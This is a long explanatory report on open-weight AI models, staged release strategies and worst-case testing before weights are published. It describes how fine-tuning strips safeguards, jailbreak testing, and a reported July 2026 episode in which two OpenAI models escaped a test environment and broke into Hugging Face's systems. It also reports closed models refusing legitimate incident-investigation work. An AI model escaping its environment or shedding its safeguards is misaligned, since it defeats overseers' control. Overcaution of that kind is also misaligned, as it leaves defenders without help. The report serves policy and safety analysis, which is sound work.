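# Staged release of open-weight AI models and its influence on regulation

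## What it means to release a model's weights

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. A language model turns text into numbers and combines them with its weights through a long series of multiplications and additions to produce a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until these predictions are good. The result is a large file of weights, and anyone with a copy of that file and some fairly standard software has the model.

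The files range in size from less than 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion weights, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.56 terabytes. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running log of new models, considers 27 billion weights an excellent size for a reasonably good laptop.

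Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review written with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing. Much of the argument over open weights stems from this difference, because anyone who downloads the file gets the result of the training without needing the money or skill to do it.

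### Hosted, open-weight and open-source

Most people never handle the weights of the models they use. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, stays on computers under the developer's control. Its users have hosted access, which means they type into an app or their own software sends requests through a programming interface (an API). The provider can see the requests and limit, monitor or close an account. Some providers also let customers adapt a hosted model to their own data without giving them the weights.

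An open-weight model can also be offered as a hosted service. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, Willison found seven providers already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access hundreds of models. People without the hardware to run the 1.56-terabyte model can therefore still use it through a provider, under that provider's rules. If Moonshot closes a customer's account on its own service, the customer can open one with another provider.

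People often call these models "open source", but most of them are not. Software is open source when its source code is public and its licence lets anyone use, change and share it. The equivalent for a model would include the training code and a usable account of the training data. Most developers release neither. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases. None came with the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which publishes the standard definition. A restrictive licence can also disqualify a model. Meta's Llama models have public weights, but Bengio and colleagues do not count them as open source, because the licence restricts what users may do and the training code is missing.

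A public consortium in Switzerland trained a fully open model on public supercomputers and released its weights, training data and code. Outsiders can check what went into such a model and, with enough computing power, train it again. With only the weights, they can run and alter a model but mostly have to rely on the developer's account of how it was made.

### What a person with the file can do

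The most ordinary thing is to run the model in private. A law firm can put confidential papers through it without sending them to another company. A model on a local device also works without a connection: Mozilla describes East African farmers who use their phones to diagnose diseased cassava plants out of network range, because the model is small enough to run on the phone itself. Researchers gain something different. Some work on how models arrive at their answers needs direct access to the weights, which an API does not give, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out. (Their framework is a joint product of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, so part of it comes from a developer with a stake in the practice.)

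The holder of the file can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new data. Fine-tuning needs far less data and computing power than the original training. For example, Singapore's government-backed AI programme chose Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, as the base for its latest regional model, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Fine-tuning is especially useful for languages with few speakers, which commercial developers have little reason to serve.

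The same technique removes safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or keep people from misusing it. Some safeguards are in the weights, because the developer trains the model to decline when, say, a user asks for working malware. Others are separate programs around the model, such as a filter that reads each answer and blocks the dangerous ones. A person running the model at home can leave the filter off, and removing the trained refusals takes only a little more work. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can at best make removing them onerous.

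Fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can sometimes weaken or remove a model's refusals by accident. Hosted models are also vulnerable, since some of the attacks that Casper and colleagues cite worked through the fine-tuning services of closed models. But unlike a developer that has released its weights, a company running such a service can inspect the data a customer submits and can shut the service off.

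Refusals also hinder legitimate work. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open weights. Hugging Face staff first tried to investigate with two of Anthropic's closed models, which refused much of the work because reverse-engineering an attack resembled launching one. The staff then made progress with a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) uses the episode to argue that the guardrails of closed models create security risks of their own. This is only one case, but defenders of computer systems will often be in the same position.

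Finally, the holder can pass the model on, altered or not. Most users therefore need no skill in fine-tuning to get a model without refusals, because one person can remove them and upload the result for others to download. Modified versions are very common, and nearly all are presumably harmless. Hugging Face hosts more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news account of the site's autumn figures.

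Tse and colleagues argue that serving and fine-tuning the largest models takes so much computing power and expertise that the danger from them lies mainly with well-resourced actors. That is probably right for a model the size of Kimi K3, but it becomes less reassuring as small models improve. In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which has 27 billion weights, came within one point of the 753-billion-weight GLM-5.2 on a widely used index of model ability.

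### What the developer gives up

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, cap the number of requests, spot unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. The developer can do none of these things for a downloaded copy.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the loss with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders soon found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version, which removed the faulty one for everybody. Later that year OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If a similar fault had turned up in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and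 asked people to use it, but nobody would have been obliged to. Companies that had already built products on the first file would have kept the fault until they chose to replace it.

A developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them, because anyone who has saved a copy can keep it or upload it elsewhere. Hugging Face and similar sites can still take the model down, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual misusers. Tse and colleagues call such releases "one-directional". A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any later date but cannot close a model once its weights are public.

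Releasing a model's weights also leaves the developer knowing less about how the model is used. A company that hosts its model can count its users and study their requests. The developer of an open-weight model can see download figures but learns little from them about who runs the model or for what purpose. When something goes wrong, the developer may never hear of it. Researchers and regulators lack the same information, which makes it harder for them to tell whether open-weight models do much harm in practice.

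Because releasing weights cannot be undone, some developers use staged release, widening access to a model in steps and leaving time between them to learn about its effects. On 23 November 2026, for example, Z.ai offered its newest model, GLM-5.4, to subscribers of its own coding service and said it would release the weights "after completing necessary safety hardening". Z.ai can still fix or withdraw the model while it is only hosted. A gap between steps does not guarantee much caution, though. In June, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 three days after offering the model to subscribers, which left little time to learn about its effects.

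Developers can copy some of a closed model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A company might send a closed model a hundred thousand programming problems through the ordinary paid service, save the answers, and train its own model to imitate them. Willison describes an investigation by Matt Lenhard into a market, apparently mostly in China, where dealers resell cheap access to closed models, sometimes to buyers gathering data for distillation. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, suggests that the developers of closed models sell American open-weight companies the right to distill them.

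### Who publishes open-weight models

At the end of 2026, most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. The main publishers are Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen). Tencent, Xiaomi and MiniMax also publish weights. In July 2026, their models, together with DeepSeek's and Z.ai's, filled the top five places on OpenRouter by weekly use, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Baidu, which had kept its models closed, now releases the weights of some of its leading ones.

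American companies still publish open-weight models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) lists Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and IBM, along with the research institute Allen AI. Many of their models are small, however. In the first seven months of 2026, the only new American models to approach the size of the Chinese ones were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 561 billion weights, and Inkling, with 952 billion, from the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. These figures come from 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer report. It adds that most American releases above 100 billion weights in that period were adaptations of Chinese models. In Europe, the best-known publisher is the French company Mistral.

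The size of the Chinese developers' lead depends on the measure. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face and counted 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models by March 2026, against 723 million for American and 163 million for European ones. Chinese models took the lead only in the summer of 2025. Download counts are crude, since automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly, while a large company may download it once and serve thousands of people. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, gives a worldwide total for Chinese models of more than 10 billion, nearly nine times Lambert and Brand's count.

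Eight of the ten busiest models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese developers had built seven of the eight. Gillin cites a similar service run by Vercel, where the open-weight share of traffic rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August. That growth is hard to dismiss, although the figures from both services surely overstate the open-weight share of all AI use. The services attract developers who compare models, and their figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

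### Why governments care

A capable model stripped of its safeguards could help someone break into computer systems or build a biological weapon, and no authority can switch off every copy. There is also little time to prepare. Hedlin cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. Governments also see open models as an industry and a source of influence abroad, which is why China promotes them in its diplomacy and the United States, after debating a ban, decided against one.

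A developer with a finished model has to decide whether to publish the weights, knowing that it cannot take them back. A regulator has to decide how to respond to such releases, including releases by companies in countries where it has no authority.

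## Choosing the stages of a release

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can still choose what to do first. If it wants to learn something while it can still change its mind, it has to do so before publishing them. *Staged release*, an online essay on the practice, points out that the term has become vaguer. OpenAI used it in 2019 for GPT-2, an early language model, to mean publishing weaker versions before the full one. People now also use it for opening a hosted model to a few customers first, or for holding back a feature such as fine-tuning.

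### What a developer can stage

A developer can stage a release by varying the size of the model, who gets access, the form of access, the permitted uses and the time between steps. Most releases combine several of these.

Developers often train the same model in several sizes, and the small ones are usually less capable. By publishing a small one first, a developer can see what people do with the weights before releasing the large one. The small model cannot be recalled, but this does little harm if it is weak. However, findings do not always carry over to the larger sizes. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that a detector trained on text from the smaller versions of GPT-2 did worse on text from the larger ones. Size has also become a poor guide to ability, as the small Qwen 3.8 27B shows.

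Giving selected people access first lets specialists test the model, and they may find problems that the developer's staff would miss. Vetting them is slow and tends to favour established institutions. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) suggests copying medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give data only to trusted researchers who meet security standards. The developer can close the accounts of specialists who work on its servers, but it can only ask those who have downloaded the weights to delete their copies, and each additional person who downloads them makes a leak more likely.

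Developers can offer access to a model through a web page, through an API or, most openly, as a download. Özcan and colleagues add the sandbox, an isolated environment in which researchers can experiment with a model without receiving the file. With every option except a download, the developer can withdraw access and study real requests as they arrive, but it also has to pay for the computers and look after other people's data. Hugging Face, which has an interest in open models because it hosts them, told a US government agency that API access makes research less reliable, for instance when the provider forces a change of version. Hosting also doesn't show the developer everything it needs to know before a download, because customers mostly cannot remove a hosted model's safeguards, as some people who later download it will.

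A licence can restrict a model to research at first and allow business use later. During the research stage, the developer hears from researchers but learns little about how the model behaves in products. Such a limit is easy to write but hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models, even though Meta's licence prohibited it. A developer can loosen its terms at any time, but tightening them usually affects only new versions, since people who already have the old one keep the terms they accepted.

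Staging a release is not much use without time between the stages. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) finds no standard interval and estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A developer that waits loses sales and attention, and a competitor may publish first. The developer can always extend an interval, but if it releases the weights too early, it cannot take them back.

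### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could continue any passage a user typed, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. So at first it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

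Four outside institutions studied GPT-2 in the meantime: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. OpenAI gave partners the model under a legal agreement, let them generate text through a secure interface, or did both. Its template agreement barred commercial use and called for a progress report every four weeks. Partners had to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it, and OpenAI could refuse permission to publish only on safety grounds.

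Sarah Kreps of Cornell and her co-author Miles McCain tested whether the larger versions wrote more convincing news. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all starting from the first sentence of a *New York Times* article about a seized North Korean ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar text, but nobody picked out the best stories. For each version, 200 people recruited online read one story each and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10. The mean score was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the two largest was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain presumed it would be with more readers.

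OpenAI took the small final gap as a reason to publish the full model. This is reasonable but limited, because the gap was measured against a model that OpenAI had itself published in August. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the version that had been public since May. Each stage raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases can add up to a large one without any single stage looking risky.

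The findings on detection were less comforting. A simple classifier could tell GPT-2's unrestricted output from human writing 88% of the time for the smallest version and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. OpenAI built a stronger detector by fine-tuning another language model, and it was about 95% accurate on the full model. Even at that accuracy, many of its flags would be wrong, because people wrote most of the text online in 2019. If 100 posts in 10,000 were machine-written and the detector was wrong 5% of the time on both kinds, it would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so about five flags in six would be false. In August OpenAI had written that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

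A centre at Middlebury that studies terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of writing, one each of white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist texts. The models produced propaganda that mostly matched the ideology and vocabulary of its sources. Fine-tuning also made the text much harder to detect. GROVER, a system from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, recognised only a small percentage of it as machine-written. But GROVER hardly ever mislabelled human writing, so the Middlebury team argued that even one or two flags per hundred posts from a single network would justify suspicion.

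OpenAI also monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. Solaiman and colleagues report some discussion of misusing GPT-2 but no sign of anyone writing the code to do it. They attribute the discussion, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of the February announcement. That coverage included OpenAI's public caution, so the warning itself may have attracted some of the interest. They admit that such monitoring would probably miss a government or a skilled criminal group.

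By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Two master's students at Brown University published a copy of the full-sized model that month. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of training it at about $50,000 of cloud computing and stressed that the two students had no previous experience with language models. They argued that, since so many others could do the same, publishing the model would help defenders, who needed such models to detect machine-written text.

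For at least two months, OpenAI withheld a model while anyone could download a near-equivalent. By November, larger language models were also public. OpenAI acknowledged this and said it had kept to the plan so that other developers would have a test case of a full staged release. The last stage provided very little protection, but the release was a good test case because it left a detailed public record of the findings from each stage.

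Replication has become far cheaper since then. Willison quotes an estimate from nanochat, a project for training small language models cheaply, that training a model as capable as GPT-2 cost $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 in January 2026. The cost of matching any given model keeps falling, although nobody can copy a leading 2026 model for such sums. An interval between stages protects the public only until somebody else publishes a similar model.

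### OPT-175B: research access on application

Meta's OPT, released in May 2022, was a family of language models that roughly matched GPT-3, OpenAI's closed successor to GPT-2. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) complained in *OPT* that outsiders could use GPT-3 through an API but could not study its weights. Meta published versions with 125 million to 30 billion weights immediately and promised one with 66 billion soon. It gave the largest, OPT-175B, only to people who applied.

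Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for access. *GPT-Free*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Meta excluded military researchers and people working with biometric or surveillance data. The licence for every model size prohibited commercial use "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse", according to Meta's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022). Meta therefore staged the release by model size, by who could use the models and by what they could use them for.

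The screening soon became a bottleneck. After twelve weeks, Meta reported that it had received more than 4,500 requests and admitted 668 organisations, including about 300 universities and 80 industry laboratories. Staff checked each form by hand and gave priority to applicants with earlier publications, an address at a university or research laboratory, and a detailed plan. These criteria are sensible ways to identify genuine researchers, but they disadvantage capable newcomers such as the two students who copied GPT-2, who might have had to wait.

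The admitted researchers planned work on protein design, mathematical proofs, content moderation and bias, among other things. Meta could have learned something about the model from much of this work, but it did not say what it would need to learn before widening access. It wrote that it would "continue to refine this release strategy" as feedback came in, before considering any use beyond research. A developer that says no more than this can widen access whatever the researchers report, or keep the model in the research stage indefinitely.

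### Two leaks: Stable Diffusion and LLaMA

Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions, went through its stages much faster. The London company Stability AI tested it with more than 10,000 people, who were making 1.7 million images a day according to the company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. The AI news site ActuIA reports that the company offered the weights to about 1,000 researchers on 10 August 2022 and to everyone on 22 August.

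The weights leaked on the message board 4chan before the public release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* gives 17 August as the date of the episode, in which 4chan users reportedly made pornographic images of celebrities. Stability's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, called the leak "unfortunate" in remarks that Mind Matters (2022) quotes from the news site TechCrunch.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* lists two things the company added before the public stage. One was a licence that allowed commercial use but made users responsible for ethical and legal use. The other was a program that checks finished images and removes unwanted ones. Users could adjust its settings, and people who already had the leaked file did not need to install it. According to the announcement, the release incorporated data from the beta test, but the announcement reports no findings about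 misuse, even though the testers must have produced millions of images for the company to examine.

LLaMA had a similar history. In February 2023 Meta offered these four language models, with 7 to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied. About a week later someone posted a link to the files on 4chan, and anyone could then download them. In July Meta published a successor, Llama 2, which most businesses could use commercially.

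In both releases the developer handed over the file itself during the restricted stage, so the restriction depended on every recipient keeping a promise. Such a stage gets the weights to qualified people early, but that is the only advantage of research access it has, and it gives the developer very little control. How much a leak matters also depends on who can run the file. OPT-175B needed 16 data-centre processors, so a stolen copy would have been useless to most people. Stable Diffusion and the smallest LLaMA could run on a home graphics card.

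### Hosted first, weights later

By 2025 and 2026 many developers were offering the finished model on their own servers first and publishing the weights afterwards. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop with developers, academics and campaigners, recommends this order because the developer can watch for unexpected harms before it gives up control. It also mentions that the weights could still leak. This risk is smaller than with LLaMA because customers never receive the weights, so a thief would have to break into the company.

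Alibaba's Qwen3.8 is a recent example. Xinhua reported that the company previewed the 2.4-trillion-weight model in late July 2026 and said it would soon publish the weights. Z.ai chose the same order for GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.4. A hosted stage is also practical for models of this size, since few people could run one at home on the first day even with the weights.

Other companies, including OpenAI with gpt-oss and Google with Gemma, publish small relatives of their flagship models and keep the flagships closed. This looks like the first stage of GPT-2's release, except that neither company has promised to publish its flagship eventually. The arrangement limits what an attacker can download and still lets the developer see how people modify its weights. The developer learns less about whether publishing the flagship would be safe, because results from a small model do not always hold for a larger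 one, as was the case with GPT-2.

### What the interval is for

A gap between hosted access and open weights gives engineers time to fix faults and prepare the files, and gives hosting companies time to get their software ready. It also has commercial benefits, because the developer is for a while the only seller of the new model and gets two rounds of press coverage. Özcan and colleagues list other commercial motives for opening a model at all, such as raising demand for the developer's other products. The developer may also be interested in safety, but the gap alone is weak evidence of that.

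What the developer does between the preview and the release of the weights is better evidence of whether the interval is mainly for safety. If it is, one would expect the developer to name the risks it is studying, give outsiders enough access to study them, and publish what they find. The published weights should differ from the preview in ways that address the findings, and the developer should at least occasionally delay or cancel a release because of them.

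By this standard, GPT-2's release does well on access and publication, but less well on whether any finding could have changed the outcome. The twelve days between Stable Diffusion's release to researchers and its public release seem to have gone mostly to legal work and packaging. Z.ai's three days with GLM-5.2 were enough to find bugs but hardly enough to study misuse, unless the company had done that before the launch. The "safety hardening" it promised for GLM-5.4 is at least a safety reason for waiting, but outsiders cannot tell when it is complete.

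OpenAI's conduct in 2025 is stronger evidence. The company announced an open-weight model, promised to test it under its own safety framework, postponed it on safety grounds, and released it as gpt-oss in August. A company gives something up by delaying a release, so a delay is more convincing than a statement of concern. Özcan and colleagues still call it a voluntary effort under an internal framework with no external oversight. Outsiders may find it hard to tell a delay for safety from a delay to finish the product.

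*Staged release* gives reasons to doubt that staging matters much at present. It argues that most new closed models are only slightly better than the last, so there is little change to make gradual, and that a company hardly needs stages if it tests thoroughly before release and monitors use afterwards. The author doubts that any company does both very well. The argument about monitoring fails for open weights, because the developer cannot monitor use after download and has to catch problems earlier. The argument about small improvements still applies. If a new model can do nothing harmful that existing downloadable models cannot, a long wait protects nobody, and the developer would do better to reserve long waits for a model that is clearly ahead of them.

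### Deciding in advance what would stop a release

Leaks, copies and short intervals all reduce what a developer can learn from waiting or how much protection the wait gives. A developer may also learn something alarming and publish anyway. In August 2019 OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might change its plan to release the full GPT-2, but did not say which findings would. By November it knew that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda, and its best detector was well short of the accuracy it had thought necessary. It still published the full model, citing the small gain in credibility over the smaller version's text and the lack of strong evidence of misuse. That may well have been the right decision for such a weak model, but OpenAI had not set a rule that anyone could check it against.

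A developer that picks its own testers can drop the critical ones, and the testers know this. OpenAI's template agreement let either side withdraw on 30 days' notice. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access, so that auditors can report unflattering results without fear of losing it. The board would also look for a wider range of users than a developer might choose. It would slow releases, need funding, and be unable to bind developers that declined to take part. Developers that did take part would find it harder to ignore a bad result.

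A developer can fix the remaining problem alone by writing down the condition for each step before taking the step that precedes it. The conditions in the table are suggestions based on the cases above, and a developer can skip or reorder stages.

| Stage | Question it answers | Condition for the next step | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected testers on the developer's servers | What harm can specialists get the model to do? | Testers have finished and are free to publish; the developer has fixed or answered each serious finding | Yes, by closing accounts |
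| Public hosted access | What do ordinary and hostile users try? | A period fixed in advance has passed, and no serious misuse has appeared that would be worse without hosted controls | Yes, for future use |
| Weights of a smaller version | How do people modify the model once they hold it? | Tests on the larger version itself show little added danger compared with models already public | No, but the larger version stays private |
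| Weights for approved researchers | What can people find only by working with the weights? | The planned studies are complete, and the developer would accept the results of a full public leak | Only if every recipient deletes the file |
| Public weights for non-commercial use | What happens when anyone can download the model? | No harm has appeared that business use would make worse | No; the developer can only loosen the terms or change them for later versions |
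| Commercial availability | How does the model behave in products? | None, as this is the last step | No, for copies that businesses already hold |

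## Testing a model before its weights are published

A condition such as "little added danger compared with models already public" is useful only if the developer can measure the danger. Developers can test a hosted model as it will run, with its filters and monitoring in place, but for an open-weight model they have to consider every version that somebody could make from the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get it to do through fine-tuning.

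In practice, testing a model before releasing its weights takes six steps. The developer identifies the threats and who might carry them out, tests the model in the form it plans to release, tests it again after training it to be harmful, compares the results with those of other models, asks outsiders to check the work, and records its decision and the reasons for it. OpenAI did most of this for gpt-oss in 2025 and published the results.

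### Naming the threats and the actors

Nearly all developers that publish safety policies concentrate on the misuse of models for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's policy also covers models that improve themselves. The company left self-improvement out of its worst-case study of gpt-oss because the model was not close to the level of concern and a little fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

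Test designers need to specify the attacker as well as the threat, because different attackers need different help from the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes describing each imagined attacker by six attributes: skill with AI, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels. Those for money range from under $1,000 to above $10 million.

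One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiologist with graduate training and little money, who works alone in a university laboratory for several months and uses AI only through ordinary consumer apps. This person already has most of the relevant knowledge, so a quiz on what the model knows would be a poor measure of the danger. Testers would learn more by watching people with similar training use the model to plan a project. Another example is a group of five criminals who want a quick profit. They are fairly good with AI and have money and rented equipment but know little about their target, so testers should find out whether the model speeds up their research on it. A policy that classed both the microbiologist and the group as "moderately capable" would lead to the same test for each.

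Many published policies are about that vague. Zhang examined those of twelve developers in April 2026. The start-up Magic describes the attacker as a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, which is specific enough to design a test around. Others write "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining the terms, and Nvidia's policy does not describe an attacker. Zhang adds that open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published no such policy, although they, unlike other developers, cannot correct a mistake after release.

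Tse and colleagues use a simpler scale with four groups: ordinary users with ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors whose resources match the model developer's. A provider of hosted access can turn some of these people away, but all of them can download weights that are public. A professional team can also upload whatever it makes, so even a model developer that worries mainly about ordinary users has to test for what professionals could give them.

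### Testing the model as shipped

Before gpt-oss, developers of open-weight models commonly estimated harm by counting how often the finished model refused unsafe requests. This count is easy to make and useful, but it depends heavily on how the requests are worded, as two outside evaluations of GLM-5.2 show.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government, downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran the model on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the results. The testers wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. The testers also gave it ten longer tasks in which it had to build a working attack on a known flaw in the Chrome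 browser's JavaScript engine, and it refused none of them.

The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relies on reporting by TechCrunch. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

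These findings are probably compatible. The harmful purpose was explicit in CAISI's 30 requests, and a model that has learned to detect such wording may still help with the same work when it is presented as ordinary engineering. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models but less often than other Chinese models.

For an open-weight model, refusals mostly show how easily a casual user can get help. CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on misuse because it did not test any version with the refusals removed. Refusals can also hide what a model can do. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, gpt-oss as shipped scored zero because it declined to answer. A developer that published only that score would appear to have a very safe model, regardless of the model's capabilities.

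### Training the model towards harm: the gpt-oss study

A worst-case fine-tuning test is meant to overcome this problem. The developer fine-tunes its own model for harmful abilities to see what a skilled misuser could achieve with it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) ran such a test for OpenAI on a nearly final version of the larger gpt-oss model and reported it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

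The testers assumed an attacker with expertise in machine learning, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Most attackers have fewer resources than this. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. But some groups have had far more money. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo underground with sarin in 1995, spent about $69 million on making the gas.

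The OpenAI team first made a version of gpt-oss that refused nearly 0% of unsafe requests and did about as well as the original on general tests, such as graduate-level science questions. Refusals therefore gave very little protection against an attacker who could modify the model this way, and the rest of the study was about how much harmful ability further training could add.

For biology, the team trained the model to use a web browser, because earlier OpenAI research had found that browsing considerably improved results on biological risk tests. The training material included public and in-house sets of biology questions. The team also took laboratory protocols from the internet, used OpenAI's closed model o3 to insert mistakes into them, and trained gpt-oss to find the mistakes. They added this exercise because the model was furthest behind human experts at debugging protocols.

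The team then gave the fine-tuned model four tests. Most of them measure harmless skills that an attacker would also need.

| Test | What it measures | Expert benchmark | Result for fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing, in multiple-choice form | 80% | One point above o3; about level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the experts and o3; slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
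| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3; about level with three other open-weight models |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding faults in 52 protocols that are not online | 80th percentile of 12 scientists with PhDs | Below o3; clearly above the other open-weight models |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Letting several copies of the model vote on each multiple-choice answer did not help.

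For hacking, the team trained gpt-oss on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, contest puzzles in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. The model worked in a terminal with common security tools and could browse the web. The team blocked every site they could find that carried solutions so that the model could not look up the answers. They saved the hardest, professional-level puzzles and five simulated computer networks for the final test.

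The fine-tuned version of gpt-oss did slightly better on the professional puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error, and every version scored below o3. On the simulated networks, all the models scored 0% unless they received hints.

Wallace and colleagues offer several reasons. The released model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. Browsing also helped little, because the model did not try it 74% of the time and found helpful information only 4% of the time. Most failures were general ones, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on a promising approach too early. Other ways of improving performance added at most four percentage points each.

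gpt-oss might solve more puzzles if given more attempts. From existing scores, the team estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own computers could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would probably give themselves away.

### Comparing the results with other models

OpenAI chose o3 as the closed model for comparison because it had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its safety policy. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If fine-tuned gpt-oss is no better than o3, it should be below the level too. OpenAI included DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking to show what an attacker could already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these three did about as well as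 the released gpt-oss without a browser.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model's weights might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not substantially advance what was possible. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This conclusion was reasonable on the evidence. The comparison with other open-weight models also presumably overstated gpt-oss's lead, because OpenAI had fine-tuned only its own model and the others would have scored higher with similar training. The result on TroubleshootingBench is harder to dismiss, because even the original gpt-oss did significantly better there than the other open-weight models. The protocols were not online, so the models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

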